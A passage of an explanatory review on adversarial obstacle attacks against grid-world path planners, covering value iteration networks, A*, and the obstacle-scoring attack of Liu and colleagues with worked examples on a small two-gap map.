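# Adversarial Obstacles in Grid-World Path Planning

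## What is a grid-world planner, and what is an adversarial map?

Grid-based path planning is the task of getting a robot, or a character in a video game, from one square of a map to another without running into anything. Search algorithms have done this reliably for decades. Over the past ten years, researchers have also trained neural networks to do it. Some of these networks may take a strange route or never arrive if one more carefully chosen square is blocked, even though the map still looks ordinary to a person.

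### Grid maps and shortest paths

A grid map is a rectangle of cells, each free or blocked, with one free cell as the start and another as the goal. A path is a sequence of neighbouring free cells from start to goal, and the shortest path is the one with the lowest total cost. Papers differ on which cells count as neighbours. In a four-direction grid, the robot moves up, down, left or right at a cost of 1 per move. An eight-direction grid adds the diagonals. *UPath* (Ananikian, Drozdov and Yakovlev, 2026) sets the cost of a diagonal move to √2, its true length, while *Path Planning using Neural A\* Search* (Yonetani, Taniai and colleagues, 2020) sets the cost of any move into a free cell to 1.

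The two-gap map is a small example with 7 rows and 7 columns. Cells are written as (row, column). Column 4 is a wall (#) with openings at rows 4 and 7. The robot starts at S, cell (4,2), and must reach G, cell (4,6), by moving up, down, left or right.

```
     1 2 3 4 5 6 7
 1   . . . # . . .
 2   . . . # . . .
 3   . . . # . . .
 4   . S . . . G .
 5   . . . # . . .
 6   . . . # . . .
 7   . . . . . . .
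```

The shortest path goes straight through the upper gap and takes 4 moves. If someone blocks (4,4), the robot has to use the lower gap at (7,4), which takes 10 moves: 5 to reach the gap and 5 more to reach the goal. Blocking (5,3) instead leaves the shortest path at 4 moves. Blocking both (4,4) and (7,4) seals the wall, so no planner can reach the goal.

Path length depends on the move rule. If the robot can also move diagonally and cut the corners of the wall, the detour through the lower gap shrinks to 6 moves. Its length is 6 under the rule of Yonetani and colleagues and about 7.7 under that of Ananikian and colleagues, so path lengths from two papers are comparable only if both use the same rule.

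### Exact planners

An exact planner is a search algorithm that returns a shortest path whenever a path exists. The standard example is A*, which dates from 1968. A* works outward from the start and keeps a list of candidate cells. For each candidate $n$ it stores $g(n)$, the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to $n$, and a heuristic $h(n)$, which estimates the remaining distance to the goal. At each step A* removes the candidate with the smallest $g(n) + h(n)$ from the list, adds that cell's free neighbours, and updates their $g$ if the new route is shorter. It stops when it removes the goal. If $h$ never overestimates the remaining distance, the heuristic is called "admissible" and the resulting path is a shortest one.

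For four-direction moves, a common admissible heuristic is the number of rows plus the number of columns between a cell and the goal. On the original two-gap map, this estimate is exactly right along the straight line, so A* examines only the start and the three cells between it and the goal. With (4,4) blocked, the estimate is poor because it ignores walls. Cells beside the closed gap still seem close to the goal, so A* has to examine 13 cells on the left side before it tries any cell in row 7. It still finds the correct 10-move path.

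A map's reference cost is the length of its shortest path, as found by an exact planner. The two-gap map has a reference cost of 4, which rises to 10 when (4,4) is blocked. A 10-move path is therefore six moves longer than necessary on the first map but optimal on the second.

### Why train a planner at all?

A learned planner uses a trained model to choose its moves. Since A* already gives the right answer, the reason for training a model is not obvious.

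Part of the answer is that a neural network can reduce search effort. A* would have skipped most of those 13 cells if its heuristic had accounted for the walls, and a network can learn to approximate such a heuristic from the whole map. Ananikian and colleagues train a network to correct the usual distance estimate, then run ordinary A* with the corrected estimate. On 64 by 64 maps of kinds absent from the training data, this cuts search effort by a factor of up to 2.2, and the paths are on average within about 3% of optimal. A* is no longer guaranteed to find a shortest path, however, because the corrected estimate can be too high.

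Another reason is that a robot may have only a photograph, while A* requires a map of which cells are free. In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) tested a network that planned paths from overhead images of Mars. They divided each image into a 16 by 16 grid and counted a cell as an obstacle if it contained a slope of 10 degrees or more. The network received only the image, without elevation data, and succeeded on 84.8% of the tasks. A more conventional pipeline, in which a classifier marked the obstacles and a planner used the resulting map, succeeded on 90.3%, but its classifier was trained on the true obstacle labels. *DAA* (2025) continues the work on image-based maps with a planner that learns from expert paths how short and smooth a route should be.

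Some robots have no overall map to search. They can still learn by trial and error through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching the goal and penalizes them for collisions. Researchers later attacked several planners trained this way.

Finally, Tamar and colleagues were curious whether a neural network could learn to plan, though they acknowledge that exact methods easily solve their artificial grid worlds. Their value iteration network (VIN) contains an approximate version of value iteration, a classic algorithm that calculates the value of each cell, meaning how good it is to be there given the goal. On new 28 by 28 maps, the VIN reached the goal without a collision 97% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a standard convolutional network, the type common in image recognition.

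A 97% success rate is good for a network planning on maps it has never seen. However, the VIN still failed on about three maps in a hundred with no attacker involved.

How badly a learned planner can fail depends on whether it still runs a search. In Neural A*, by Yonetani and colleagues, the network only supplies guidance costs to the search. When the input is an ordinary grid map, the search still respects the obstacles and always finds a path if one exists. A VIN outputs one move at a time with no search to guarantee a path, so a few bad moves can leave the robot against a wall or going in circles.

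### From adversarial examples to adversarial maps

The idea of attacking a planner through its map comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a change people could hardly see could make a network misclassify an image. The same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe such inputs as the product of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The intent matters because a network may cope well with thousands of random changes and still fail on the one an attacker picks.

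NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes only the input to a trained model and not the model itself. For a grid planner the input is the map, and the natural change is an insertion, which blocks one or more free cells. An insertion is on-path if it blocks any cell of the path the planner took on the original map, and off-path otherwise. For a planner that took the straight route on the two-gap map, blocking (4,4) is on-path and blocking (5,3) is off-path. The definition uses the planner's own path, even if that path was a poor one. If a learned planner had gone through (5,3) on its way to the upper gap, blocking that cell would be an on-path insertion.

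In *A Training-based Identification Approach to VIN Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2018) apply the definition of adversarial examples to maps. An adversarial map contains added obstacles that would lead a learning algorithm to plan a very different path, although a human observer would take the map for a normal one. Their maps are 28 by 28 grids with randomly placed obstacles and moves in eight directions. Each adversarial version has one more obstacle than the original.

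Wang and colleagues assumed, without asking anyone, that the altered maps looked normal to people, as this definition requires. The assumption is plausible because one extra block in a random scatter over 784 cells is hard to notice. It would be less plausible for an obstacle that closes the only door in a wall.

The other half of Wang and colleagues' definition is looser than it first appears, because it covers very different paths whether they are correct or the result of a planner fault. A planner fault is a failure to reach a reachable goal, or a path clearly longer than the reference cost of the same map. With (4,4) blocked, a sensible planner should head for the lower gap, but doing so with (5,3) blocked instead would be a fault.

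### What the attacker knows and wants

In *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who knows the map, the robot's current position and its goal. They think this is reasonable because robots tend to work in the same place day after day. Researchers who study attacks on learned planners usually also assume that the attacker knows the type of planner and can therefore find the path it takes on the original map.

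Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the planner. A white-box attacker has access to its inner workings, such as the values that a trained network assigns to each cell. A black-box attacker can at most submit maps and look at the paths the planner returns. NIST also recognises gray-box attacks, where the attacker knows, for example, a network's design but not its trained parameters. It regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case.

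The attacker also needs a way to get the obstacle onto the map. The obstacle could be a real object, or it could exist only in software. Szvoren and colleagues used a malicious program that changed the robot's cost map (the grid that records where the robot can drive and how strongly to avoid each cell) but not the room.

As for aims, the most drastic is that the robot never arrives. A milder one is delay. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Band-based Adversarial Training for Generalized Attack Immunity of A3C Path Finding*, combine the two in a single score,

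$$F = \omega_1 \max(T - \varepsilon, 0) + \omega_2 d,$$

where $T$ is the time the robot took, $\varepsilon$ is a limit for normal travel time, and $d$ is the straight-line distance between the place where the robot ended up and its goal. The weight $\omega_2$ is larger than $\omega_1$ because they consider non-arrival the worse outcome. Any score above zero counts as a successful attack, so a run that only just exceeds the limit qualifies. Their illustrations are less marginal, with delays of ten to hundreds of times the normal duration.

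A third possibility is to divert the robot. Szvoren and colleagues point out that an attacker could steer a delivery robot along a route, or through a point, where a thief is waiting. To keep the risk of detection low, they limit the attacker to a single obstacle and prefer delaying a robot to stopping it.

### Where the attacks came from

Most of the early work comes from one group at Beijing Jiaotong University, with Wenjia Niu as a recurring author. The group published an attack on VINs in 2017 and attacks on three planners that learn by trial and error in 2018. The first of these three, Q-learning, keeps a table of scores for every move in every cell. The second, the deep Q-network (DQN), replaces the table with a neural network. Bai, Niu and colleagues (2018) attacked it with access to its internal scores in *Adversarial Examples Construction Towards White-Box Q Table Variation in DQN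 Pathfinding Training*. The third, asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), trains through many parallel learners and was attacked by Chen and colleagues. The 2017 and 2018 papers cover four kinds of planner, but they share too many authors to count as independent confirmations of one another. The group returned to A3C in Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), *Adversarial retraining attack of asynchronous advantage actor‐critic based pathfinding*. The 2025 work of Szvoren and colleagues, from University College London, attacks A*.

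## How does a value iteration network plan, and why can one obstacle mislead it?

A value iteration network (VIN) steers the robot towards cells with higher values, so errors in those values can lead to a bad path. One added obstacle can cause such errors in several ways. In the simplest case, the network stops calculating before information about the goal has spread around the obstacle.

### Value iteration

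Value iteration dates from the 1950s. It gives every cell a value of 0 and then recalculates all the values together, round after round, with the Bellman update:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big]$$

Here $s$ is a cell, $a$ is a move, $R(s,a)$ is the reward for making it, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the move takes the robot to cell $s'$. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression in brackets is the move's score, usually written $Q(s,a)$, and a cell's value is the score of its best move. In a grid world where moves always succeed, the sum is the value of the cell the move leads to. After enough rounds, the values converge to the optimal ones.

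On the two-gap map, suppose entering the goal gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. After one round, the cells next to the goal have a value of 1, and after two rounds, the cells two moves away have a value of 0.9. A cell $d$ moves from the goal gets the value $0.9^{d-1}$ in round $d$ and keeps it. The start is 4 moves away, so it gets 0.729 in round 4. Once the values settle, a robot follows a shortest path if it always steps to the neighbour with the highest value, or into the goal when the goal is adjacent.

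### From the algorithm to a network

Tamar and colleagues built the VIN on the observation that a round of value iteration resembles a layer of an image-recognition network. Such a layer performs convolutions, which replace the number in each cell with a weighted sum over that cell and its neighbours. The weights are the same everywhere on the grid. Their network plans in five steps:

1. It takes in two grids of zeros and ones. One marks the blocked cells and the other marks the goal.
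2. Two convolutions turn these grids into a reward map, with one number per cell. The researchers did not specify the rewards, which the network has to learn.
3. The planning part runs $K$ rounds of approximate value iteration on the reward map.
4. The network reads off the scores at the robot's current cell, and a final layer converts them into a probability for each of the eight possible moves.
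5. The robot makes the most probable move, and the network repeats step 4 at the new cell.

In each round of step 3, the network computes

$$Q_a(s) = \sum_{\delta} \Big( W^R_{a,\delta}\, R(s+\delta) + W^V_{a,\delta}\, V(s+\delta) \Big), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q_a(s)$$

where $\delta$ runs over the cell itself and its eight neighbours, $R$ is the learned reward map, and $W^R$ and $W^V$ are learned weights. Tamar and colleagues used ten of these score maps, or "action channels", for eight moves. The channels need not match the moves one to one, because the final layer learns how to translate them.

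All $K$ rounds share the same weights, as in true value iteration. When Tamar and colleagues gave each round its own weights, the success rate on 16 by 16 maps fell from 99.3% to 95.6%. The map and the goal stay the same during a trip, so the network can calculate the values once and use them for the whole path.

### Training and accuracy on ordinary maps

Tamar and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 random maps for each map size. On each map, an exact planner found seven shortest paths between random starts and goals. The planner's move at each cell along these paths served as a training example. Training adjusted all the weights, including those that produce the reward map, to make these moves more probable. Although the network never received correct rewards or values to copy, it learned rewards that were strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative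 everywhere else.

The researchers then tested the VIN on new random maps. A path counted as a success if it reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

| Map size | Rounds ($K$) | VIN success | Standard convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 10 | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| 16 by 16 | 20 | 99.3% | 87.6% |
| 28 by 28 | 36 | 97% | 74.2% |

The successful VIN paths were on average less than a tenth of a move longer than the shortest path. A VIN can also learn by trial and error, without example paths, but it did less well that way, reaching the goal on 90.9% of 8 by 8 maps and 82.5% of 16 by 16 maps with four-direction moves.

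A network can predict single moves well and still fail to complete a path. On the 28 by 28 maps, another type of network had a slightly lower prediction error than the VIN but completed only 76.6% of its paths. Tamar and colleagues think the VIN's errors fall on less important parts of the route.

The number of value iteration rounds, $K$, was chosen to keep the network small while letting information about the goal reach every cell. On an empty 28 by 28 map with eight-direction moves, no two cells are more than 27 moves apart, so a $K$ of 36 leaves at least nine rounds for detours.

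### Eight rounds on the two-gap map

Nine spare rounds are plenty for a detour around a single block in open space, but they may not be enough if the block closes a gap and forces the robot to take a long detour.

Suppose a planner runs $K = 8$ rounds on the two-gap map with four-direction moves. For now, we assume that it follows the Bellman update exactly and that walls stop values from spreading. After $k$ rounds, only cells within $k$ moves of the goal have values that depend on it. On the original map, the goal's value reaches the start in round 4, so eight rounds are more than enough.

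With (4,4) now blocked, the grid below shows the round in which each cell first receives a value from the goal. The round number equals the cell's distance from the goal in moves.

```
      1  2  3  4  5  6  7
 1   14 13 12  #  4  3  4
 2   13 12 11  #  3  2  3
 3   12 11 10  #  2  1  2
 4   11 10  9  #  1  G  1
 5   10  9  8  #  2  1  2
 6    9  8  7  #  3  2  3
 7    8  7  6  5  4  3  4
```

The start, at (4,2), is now 10 moves from the goal, and its free neighbours are 9 or 11 moves away. When the planner stops after round 8, only six of the 21 free cells to the left of the wall have a value above 0, and none of them is next to the start. Every move from the start therefore scores 0, so the scores give no basis for choosing between moves. An exact planner such as A* has no fixed number of rounds and finds the 10-move path.

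The failure depends on the move rule. If the agent can move diagonally and cut corners, the detour is only 6 moves long, so eight rounds are enough.

Tamar and colleagues point out that if a cell is $L$ moves from the goal, a prediction made there with fewer than $L$ rounds does not depend on where the goal is, which they call unacceptable. However, they set the number of rounds, $K$, by the size of the map and not by the obstacles on it, so the network gets no extra rounds when an attacker lengthens the route.

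This explanation applies when the obstacle closes a gap. It probably accounts for few failures on 28 by 28 maps with randomly scattered obstacles, where a detour around one more block usually adds at most a move or two.

### Values that pass through walls

In a real VIN, walls weaken the values spreading from the goal but do not stop them. Exact value iteration considers only the moves that the robot can make from each cell. A VIN uses the same weights in every cell, so it cannot directly rule out a move into a wall. It can only discourage the move by giving blocked cells a low reward.

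The planner can go wrong if it treats a move into a blocked cell as possible, at a penalty of 0.6. Suppose the rewards are the same as in the earlier example, (4,4) is blocked, and the planner again runs eight rounds. The best-scoring move from the start is now right, to (4,3). From there, the best-scoring move is into the blocked cell, with a score of $-0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.21$. The free route from (4,3) takes 9 moves, and eight rounds are too few to find it, so the robot drives into the obstacle.

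With ten rounds, the free route scores $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ at (4,3), and the robot takes it. Raising the penalty to 0.9 would also prevent the collision, but eight rounds would still be too few for the free route's value to reach (4,3).

Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, looked for this problem in a VIN trained on 4,000 mazes. In 24.6% of cells, the VIN scored at least one move into a wall at least as high as a possible move. These errors don't always lead to a collision, because the robot only makes the top-scoring move, but Ishida and Henriques still considered the risk unacceptable for a real robot.

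Ishida and Henriques reproduced the near-perfect results on the kind of maps that Tamar and colleagues used, but their VIN completed 75.6% of its trips through new 15 by 15 mazes. In one example, the robot got stuck beside a false peak, a cell that was not the goal but had a higher value than the cells around it. They then built CALVIN, a version that learns to predict which moves are possible in each cell. CALVIN ranked a move into a wall too high in only 1.6% of cells and completed 99% of the trips.

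Values that pass through walls can also help. In *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a standard VIN with 30 rounds on 25 by 25 mazes. It solved 49% of the tasks whose shortest path was between 60 and 130 moves, counting turns on the spot as moves. If walls had stopped the values, information about the goal would usually not have reached the start. A likely explanation is that the goal is never more than 24 cells away, ignoring walls, so 30 rounds are enough to convey its rough direction. That was rarely enough for paths of 130 to 230 moves, where success fell to 3%.

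### Other possible causes

An obstacle inserted off the shortest path can still affect a VIN. The network computes its reward map with two 3 by 3 convolutions, so each cell's reward depends on a 5 by 5 block of the map. Blocking (5,3) on the two-gap map can therefore change the reward of every cell on the straight path except the goal. The change would have to be large to matter here, since the straight route is worth 0.729 at the start and the detour only 0.387. *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning* (2021) describes a VIN's reward map as messy and sensitive to the map's settings, and suggests that this may reduce accuracy on large or unfamiliar mazes. That judgement comes from pictures of the reward map, not from an experiment that isolated the effect.

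A small change can alter which move the network picks when two moves have nearly the same score, and near-ties are common in open space. Suppose the goal is ten columns and five rows away on an empty map with eight-direction moves. The robot can make five diagonal and five straight moves in any order, which gives 252 equally short paths. Schleich, Klamt and Behnke (2019), in *Value Iteration Networks on Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, compared a VIN's moves with those of an A* planner on 32 by 32 maps. The two agreed on only 80% of moves, yet the VIN reached the goal 92% of the time, partly because several moves were sometimes equally good. An inserted obstacle does no harm if it switches the network from one shortest path to another, but it can do harm if the slightly worse move in a near-tie leads into a dead end.

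A single bad move can make the whole trip fail by trapping the robot in a loop. The values stay fixed during a trip, so a VIN that always picks the most probable move will make the same move every time the robot is in a given cell. If the robot ever returns to a cell, it will repeat the same loop until someone stops it. For example, if the network correctly sends the robot from (4,2) to (4,3) but then wrongly sends it back, the robot will keep moving between those two cells. A* avoids this by keeping track of the routes it has already tried.

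An altered map may also be too different from the training maps. This is more plausible when the added block closes a doorway than when it joins a random scatter of blocks, because a random map with one extra block looks much like any other random map. On random maps, the attacker's choice of cell may matter more, since a 28 by 28 map usually has hundreds of free cells.

A cell that misleads one VIN may be harmless to another trained on the same maps, because chance in training could also play a part. In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) found that VINs' performance often varied with the random numbers used to start training, and that small changes to the training settings could have large effects.

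All of these explanations are possible, and the papers that attacked VINs did not measure them separately. Wang and colleagues (2018), for instance, sorted their results by how the path had changed, not by what had gone wrong inside the network. To find the cause, researchers would need to rerun the same altered maps with, for example, more rounds or the reward map held fixed.

### What later versions improved

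Most later work on VINs has tried to make them plan over longer distances. In tests by Schleich and colleagues, the standard VIN's success rate fell from 92% on 32 by 32 maps to 72% on 64 by 64 and 32% on 128 by 128. Their version keeps full detail near the robot and uses a coarser map further away, so information about a distant goal passes through fewer cells. It reached the goal on 89% of the 128 by 128 maps.

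Adding rounds to a standard VIN does not work. Each round is another layer of the network, and the signal that corrects the weights during training tends to fade or grow out of control as it passes back through many layers. On 25 by 25 mazes, Wang and colleagues found that a standard VIN with 150 rounds failed almost every task, including those with short paths. Their highway VIN adds connections that skip over layers, which made it possible to train a network with 300 rounds. It solved 90% of the tasks with paths of 130 to 230 moves, while the standard VIN solved at most 8%.

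Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) went much further in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* with DT-VIN, a version that has up to 5,000 rounds. DT-VIN also calculates separate weights for each cell from the surrounding patch of the map, instead of using the same weights everywhere. A move towards a wall can then have different weights from a move into open space. When they went back to using the same weights for every cell in a 600-round version, success dropped sharply.

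During training, DT-VIN also has to predict the right move at many intermediate rounds, once enough rounds have passed for information to travel the length of the path. This gives the earlier layers a more direct training signal. The table shows success rates on 100 by 100 mazes, grouped by the length of the shortest path.

| Network | Up to 600 moves | 600 to 1,200 moves | 1,200 to 1,800 moves |
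|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VIN | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Highway VIN | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| DT-VIN | 99.98% | 99.6% | 88.7% |

In these tests, a robot could take up to 10,000 moves and still succeed, so success did not require a short path. Even so, nearly all of DT-VIN's successful paths were optimal. Highway VIN more often reached the goal by a longer route than necessary.

DT-VIN addresses two of the weaknesses described above. It runs thousands of rounds, which gives information time to travel around a long detour, and its weights depend on the map, which can reduce the flow of values through walls. Even with both changes, it could still choose the wrong move at a near-tie or get stuck in a loop.

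The 2024 tests used automatically generated mazes. Neither paper blocked a carefully chosen cell in a maze that the network could solve and then ran the network again. No such test appears to have been published for any later VIN, so nobody knows how much harder these networks are to mislead with a single obstacle.

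## How is an obstacle chosen against a value iteration network?

The surest way to find an obstacle that misleads a VIN is to try every free cell. On a 28 by 28 map, this usually means running the network on hundreds of altered maps. The first published attack on VINs replaces most of these trials with a formula. It starts from the VIN's path on the original map, scores every free cell off that path, and blocks the cells with the highest scores.

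Liu and colleagues published the attack in 2017. Chen et al. (2019), from the same Beijing group, assessed it in a survey of attacks on reinforcement learning.

### Three rules of thumb

The designers of the attack suspected that a VIN would be easy to mislead because it plans over the whole map with rewards that it has predicted itself, so errors in the predictions can build up. To find out where an obstacle would do the most damage, they made some trial insertions and drew three rules from the results:

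- The further an obstacle is from the VIN's path, the less it disturbs the path.
- Obstacles around the turning points of the path work most often.
- The closer an obstacle is to the goal, the less likely it is to change the path.

Chen et al. criticise the attack for taking its rules from successful examples without analysing the algorithm. Still, the way a VIN works makes all three rules plausible.

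An obstacle's distance from the path should matter because the 5 by 5 block around each path cell determines the reward there. An obstacle three or more rows or columns away from every path cell lies outside all of these blocks. It can still affect the path through the values of other cells, but less directly.

In open space, the possible places to turn often have nearly equal values, so a slight change in those values can move the turn.

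Differences in value between neighboring cells are largest close to the goal. In the earlier example with a discount of 0.9, a cell one move from the goal is worth 0.1 more than a cell two moves away. Between cells 20 and 21 moves away, the difference is only about 0.014. An error of 0.05 could therefore change the robot's choice far from the goal but would probably not matter next to it. A trained VIN learns its own weights, so the real numbers will differ.

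### Turning the rules into a score

The attacker needs the map, the start, the goal and the VIN's path on the original map. The designers considered the path easy to get. The attacker would have to submit the map to the robot's planner or watch the robot make the trip.

Let $X$ be the set of cells on the VIN's path and $T$ the set of turning points, where the path changes direction. For a free cell $y$ off the path, the attacker calculates three distances, with $r$ and $c$ standing for row and column and $g$ for the goal:

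$$d_{\text{path}} = \min_{x \in X} \sqrt{(x_r - y_r)^2 + (x_c - y_c)^2}$$

$$d_{\text{turn}} = \min_{t \in T} \max\big(|t_r - y_r|,\, |t_c - y_c|\big)$$

$$d_{\text{goal}} = \max\big(|g_r - y_r|,\, |g_c - y_c|\big)$$

The distance to the path is Euclidean, measured in a straight line. The other two distances are Chebyshev distances, which take the larger of the row difference and the column difference. On an empty map, the Chebyshev distance is the number of moves a robot needs if it can move diagonally.

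The score is a weighted sum:

$$v(y) = \omega_{\text{path}}\, d_{\text{path}} + \omega_{\text{turn}}\, d_{\text{turn}} + \omega_{\text{goal}}\, d_{\text{goal}}$$

With constant weights, all three terms would grow with distance. This suits the third rule, which favours cells far from the goal, but the other two rules require the opposite. The weights $\omega_{\text{path}}$ and $\omega_{\text{turn}}$ therefore shrink exponentially as their distances grow, so each of these two terms peaks at a short distance and then falls towards zero. One parameter per term sets where the peak lies and how quickly the term falls. The weight $\omega_{\text{goal}}$ stays constant because the designers considered the goal rule the least important.

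Cells that are already blocked or on the VIN's path score 0. Every other cell scores above 0, so the method adds obstacles only off that path, which makes it easier to tell a planner fault from a necessary detour.

To place several obstacles, the attacker picks the highest-ranked cells. The formula scores each cell separately, so it doesn't account for two obstacles that would work especially well together. It also ignores walls, so a cell just behind a wall counts as close to the path even if the robot would need a long detour to get there.

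### Scoring four cells by hand

The straight path on the original two-gap map has no turning points, so the turning-point term does not apply. Suppose instead that the upper gap at (4,4) was closed from the start and the VIN takes the path marked with asterisks. The robot moves in four directions.

```
     1 2 3 4 5 6 7
 1   . . . # . . .
 2   . . . # . . .
 3   . . . # . . .
 4   . S . # . G .
 5   . * . # . * .
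 6   . * . # . * .
 7   . * * * * * .
```

The path takes 10 moves and turns at (7,2) and (7,6). This example uses $\omega_{\text{path}} = e^{-d_{\text{path}}}$, $\omega_{\text{turn}} = e^{-d_{\text{turn}}}$ and $\omega_{\text{goal}} = 0.01$. These weights have the right general shape but are not the settings from the experiment. With them, the path and turn terms each peak at 0.368, at a distance of 1.

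Cell (6,3), just inside the first turn, is one cell from the path, one from the turning point and three from the goal. Its score is 0.368 + 0.368 + 0.03 = 0.766. The table compares it with three other cells.

| Cell | Path distance | Turn distance | Goal distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6,1), outside the first turn | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.786 |
| (6,3), inside the first turn | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.766 |
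| (4,7), next to the goal | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.527 |
| (2,1), far from the path | 2.24 | 5 | 5 | 0.323 |

The ranking follows the rules, with cells near a turn first, a cell beside the goal lower, and a remote cell last. But the formula does not distinguish the inside of a turn from the outside. The highest-scoring cell, (6,1), is not on any shortest path from the start to the goal, so blocking it could mislead a VIN only by changing the rewards or values nearby.

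Cell (6,3) seems a better choice because 12 of the map's 16 shortest paths go through it. Blocking it leaves the VIN's own path open but removes most of the equally short alternatives. If the network's values slightly favoured one of those alternatives after the change, it could fail. The formula ranks (6,3) lower only because it is closer to the goal.

The ranking also depends on the weights. If $\omega_{\text{goal}}$ is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the remote cell (2,1) scores 0.77 and ranks above (4,7), which scores 0.62. If the other two weights shrink half as fast with distance, their terms peak two cells away, and the method no longer favors cells that touch the path.

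### The experiment on 5,000 maps

The attack's designers tested it on 28 by 28 maps, using the VIN code that Tamar and colleagues released. They generated 20,000 maps with random starts and goals and trained the network on half of them. They removed the maps in the other half on which the VIN failed to reach the goal, then picked 5,000 of the rest for the test.

Removing the failures was sensible, since including them would have made the attack look more effective than it was. However, the VIN's path did not have to be as short as possible. In one of the designers' illustrations, the network takes a longer route to the goal than necessary.

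They then added different numbers of obstacles and recorded whether each attack succeeded. For comparison, they placed obstacles at random within selected areas, such as those around turning points. Both methods succeeded more often with more obstacles, but the scoring formula's success rate rose more. The formula also did much better than random placement when there were few obstacles.

In one example, the designers took the five highest-scoring cells on a map and blocked them one at a time. Four of the five obstacles changed the VIN's path, so a single off-path obstacle can be enough, but one map is weak evidence of the usual success rate. The designers also showed several maps with two obstacles drawn at random from the top five cells, but they had selected examples that worked well.

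An attack counted as a success if it changed the robot's path. Wang and colleagues say the designers compared the paths before and after each attack by eye, which is slow. They put the time for 100 pairs at about 300 seconds, so 5,000 pairs would take more than four hours. More importantly, a harmless sidestep could count as a success, the same as a failure to reach the goal.

### Why many attacks failed

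The designers acknowledged that their success rates were not very high. They attributed this to the variety of the test maps and noted that hardly any obstacle can interfere with the path when the start and goal are very close together.

Short trips probably explain only some of the failures. On an empty 28 by 28 grid, a randomly chosen start and goal are within five moves only about one time in eight, counting a diagonal step as one move. When Wang and colleagues later used the same method to add one obstacle to each of 5,000 maps, the VIN's path did not change on 2,088 of them, or about 42%.

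Some of the other failed attacks may be cases where the VIN worked properly. If the original path was a shortest one, it still is after the obstacle is added, so a planner that keeps the same path is correct. The attack can succeed only if the network has a weakness near the chosen cell or switches to another equally short path.

The scores may also have led to the wrong choice of cells. The designers compared the complete formula with random placement but did not test the three rules separately, so one rule may produce most of the formula's effect while another makes the choice worse, as the goal rule may do on the small map above.

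The comparison with random placement is also hard to interpret because some of the random obstacles were placed near turning points, which roughly follows the second rule. This made random placement a stronger baseline than picking from the whole map, so the formula's lead is more impressive. However, the experiment did not measure how often an obstacle in an arbitrary free cell would change the path. Someone who runs a robot would want to know this, because boxes and furniture can end up almost anywhere without an attacker.

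### One network and one map size

Chen et al. object that tests on 28 by 28 maps are not enough to establish the method's accuracy. The method may work less well on larger maps because the formula's path and turn terms have fixed peaks, while its goal term keeps growing with distance. With the weights from the worked example, the path and turn terms can add up to at most 0.74. The goal term can reach 0.27 on a 28 by 28 map and 0.99 on a 100 by 100 map, where it could outweigh the other two combined. An attacker would probably have to adjust the weights for each map size.

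Chen et al. class the attack as black-box because it uses none of the network's internal numbers. However, the attacker knows that the planner is a VIN, which is closer to what NIST calls gray-box. The formula doesn't use this knowledge directly, and an attacker could calculate the same scores from any planner's path. The attack's designers expected it to work on other planners trained by reinforcement learning but tested it only on a VIN.

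The experiment also attacked the same network that produced the original path. An attacker who cannot observe the robot's planner would have to train a substitute, and the two networks could take different paths on the same map. The substitute's highest-scoring cells might then be far from the real robot's path.

### Trying every cell, or using gradients

*Adversarial Plannning* (2022) avoids exhaustive trials on every new map by running them on a set of mazes first and reusing the results. It attacks D\* Lite, a search algorithm designed to update its path efficiently when the map changes. In each of 500 random 15 by 15 mazes, the researchers tried a wall in every cell of the original path to find the cell where it lengthened the path most. They saved the 3 by 3 pattern around that cell in a table, which an attacker can use to choose cells in other mazes. One wall made the path 2.48 steps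 longer on average, and up to two walls made it 4.62 steps longer.

These are on-path insertions, which the attack on VINs rules out. Trying only the cells on the path makes sense against a planner that finds shortest paths, because blocking any other cell cannot make its path longer. Against a VIN, an exhaustive search would also have to try the cells off the path. This would be slow, but running it on even a few hundred maps would show what share of free cells can mislead the network and whether those cells follow the three rules.

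A white-box attacker could narrow the search with gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each input affects the output. Calculating them for each map cell shows where a small change would most reduce the probability of a good move. But an obstacle is a large change, turning a free cell into a blocked one, so the attacker would still have to run the network on the most promising candidates.

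The 2017 attack uses neither gradients nor repeated trials on the map under attack. A stronger attack could probably find harmful cells that the 2017 formula misses, so when the 2017 attack fails on a map, that is only weak evidence that the map is safe.

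## How are obstacles chosen against planners trained by trial and error?

A VIN receives the whole map and plans a new path for each trip. Planners trained by trial and error usually practise on one map until they learn a good route through it, and they sense only their surroundings at each move. In its 2018 attacks on Q-learning, DQN and A3C, the Beijing group chose obstacles based on the route the planner had learned on the original map, or on the scores that determined that route.

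### Learning one map

After each move it tries, a Q-learning robot corrects that move's score in its table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \Big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big]$$

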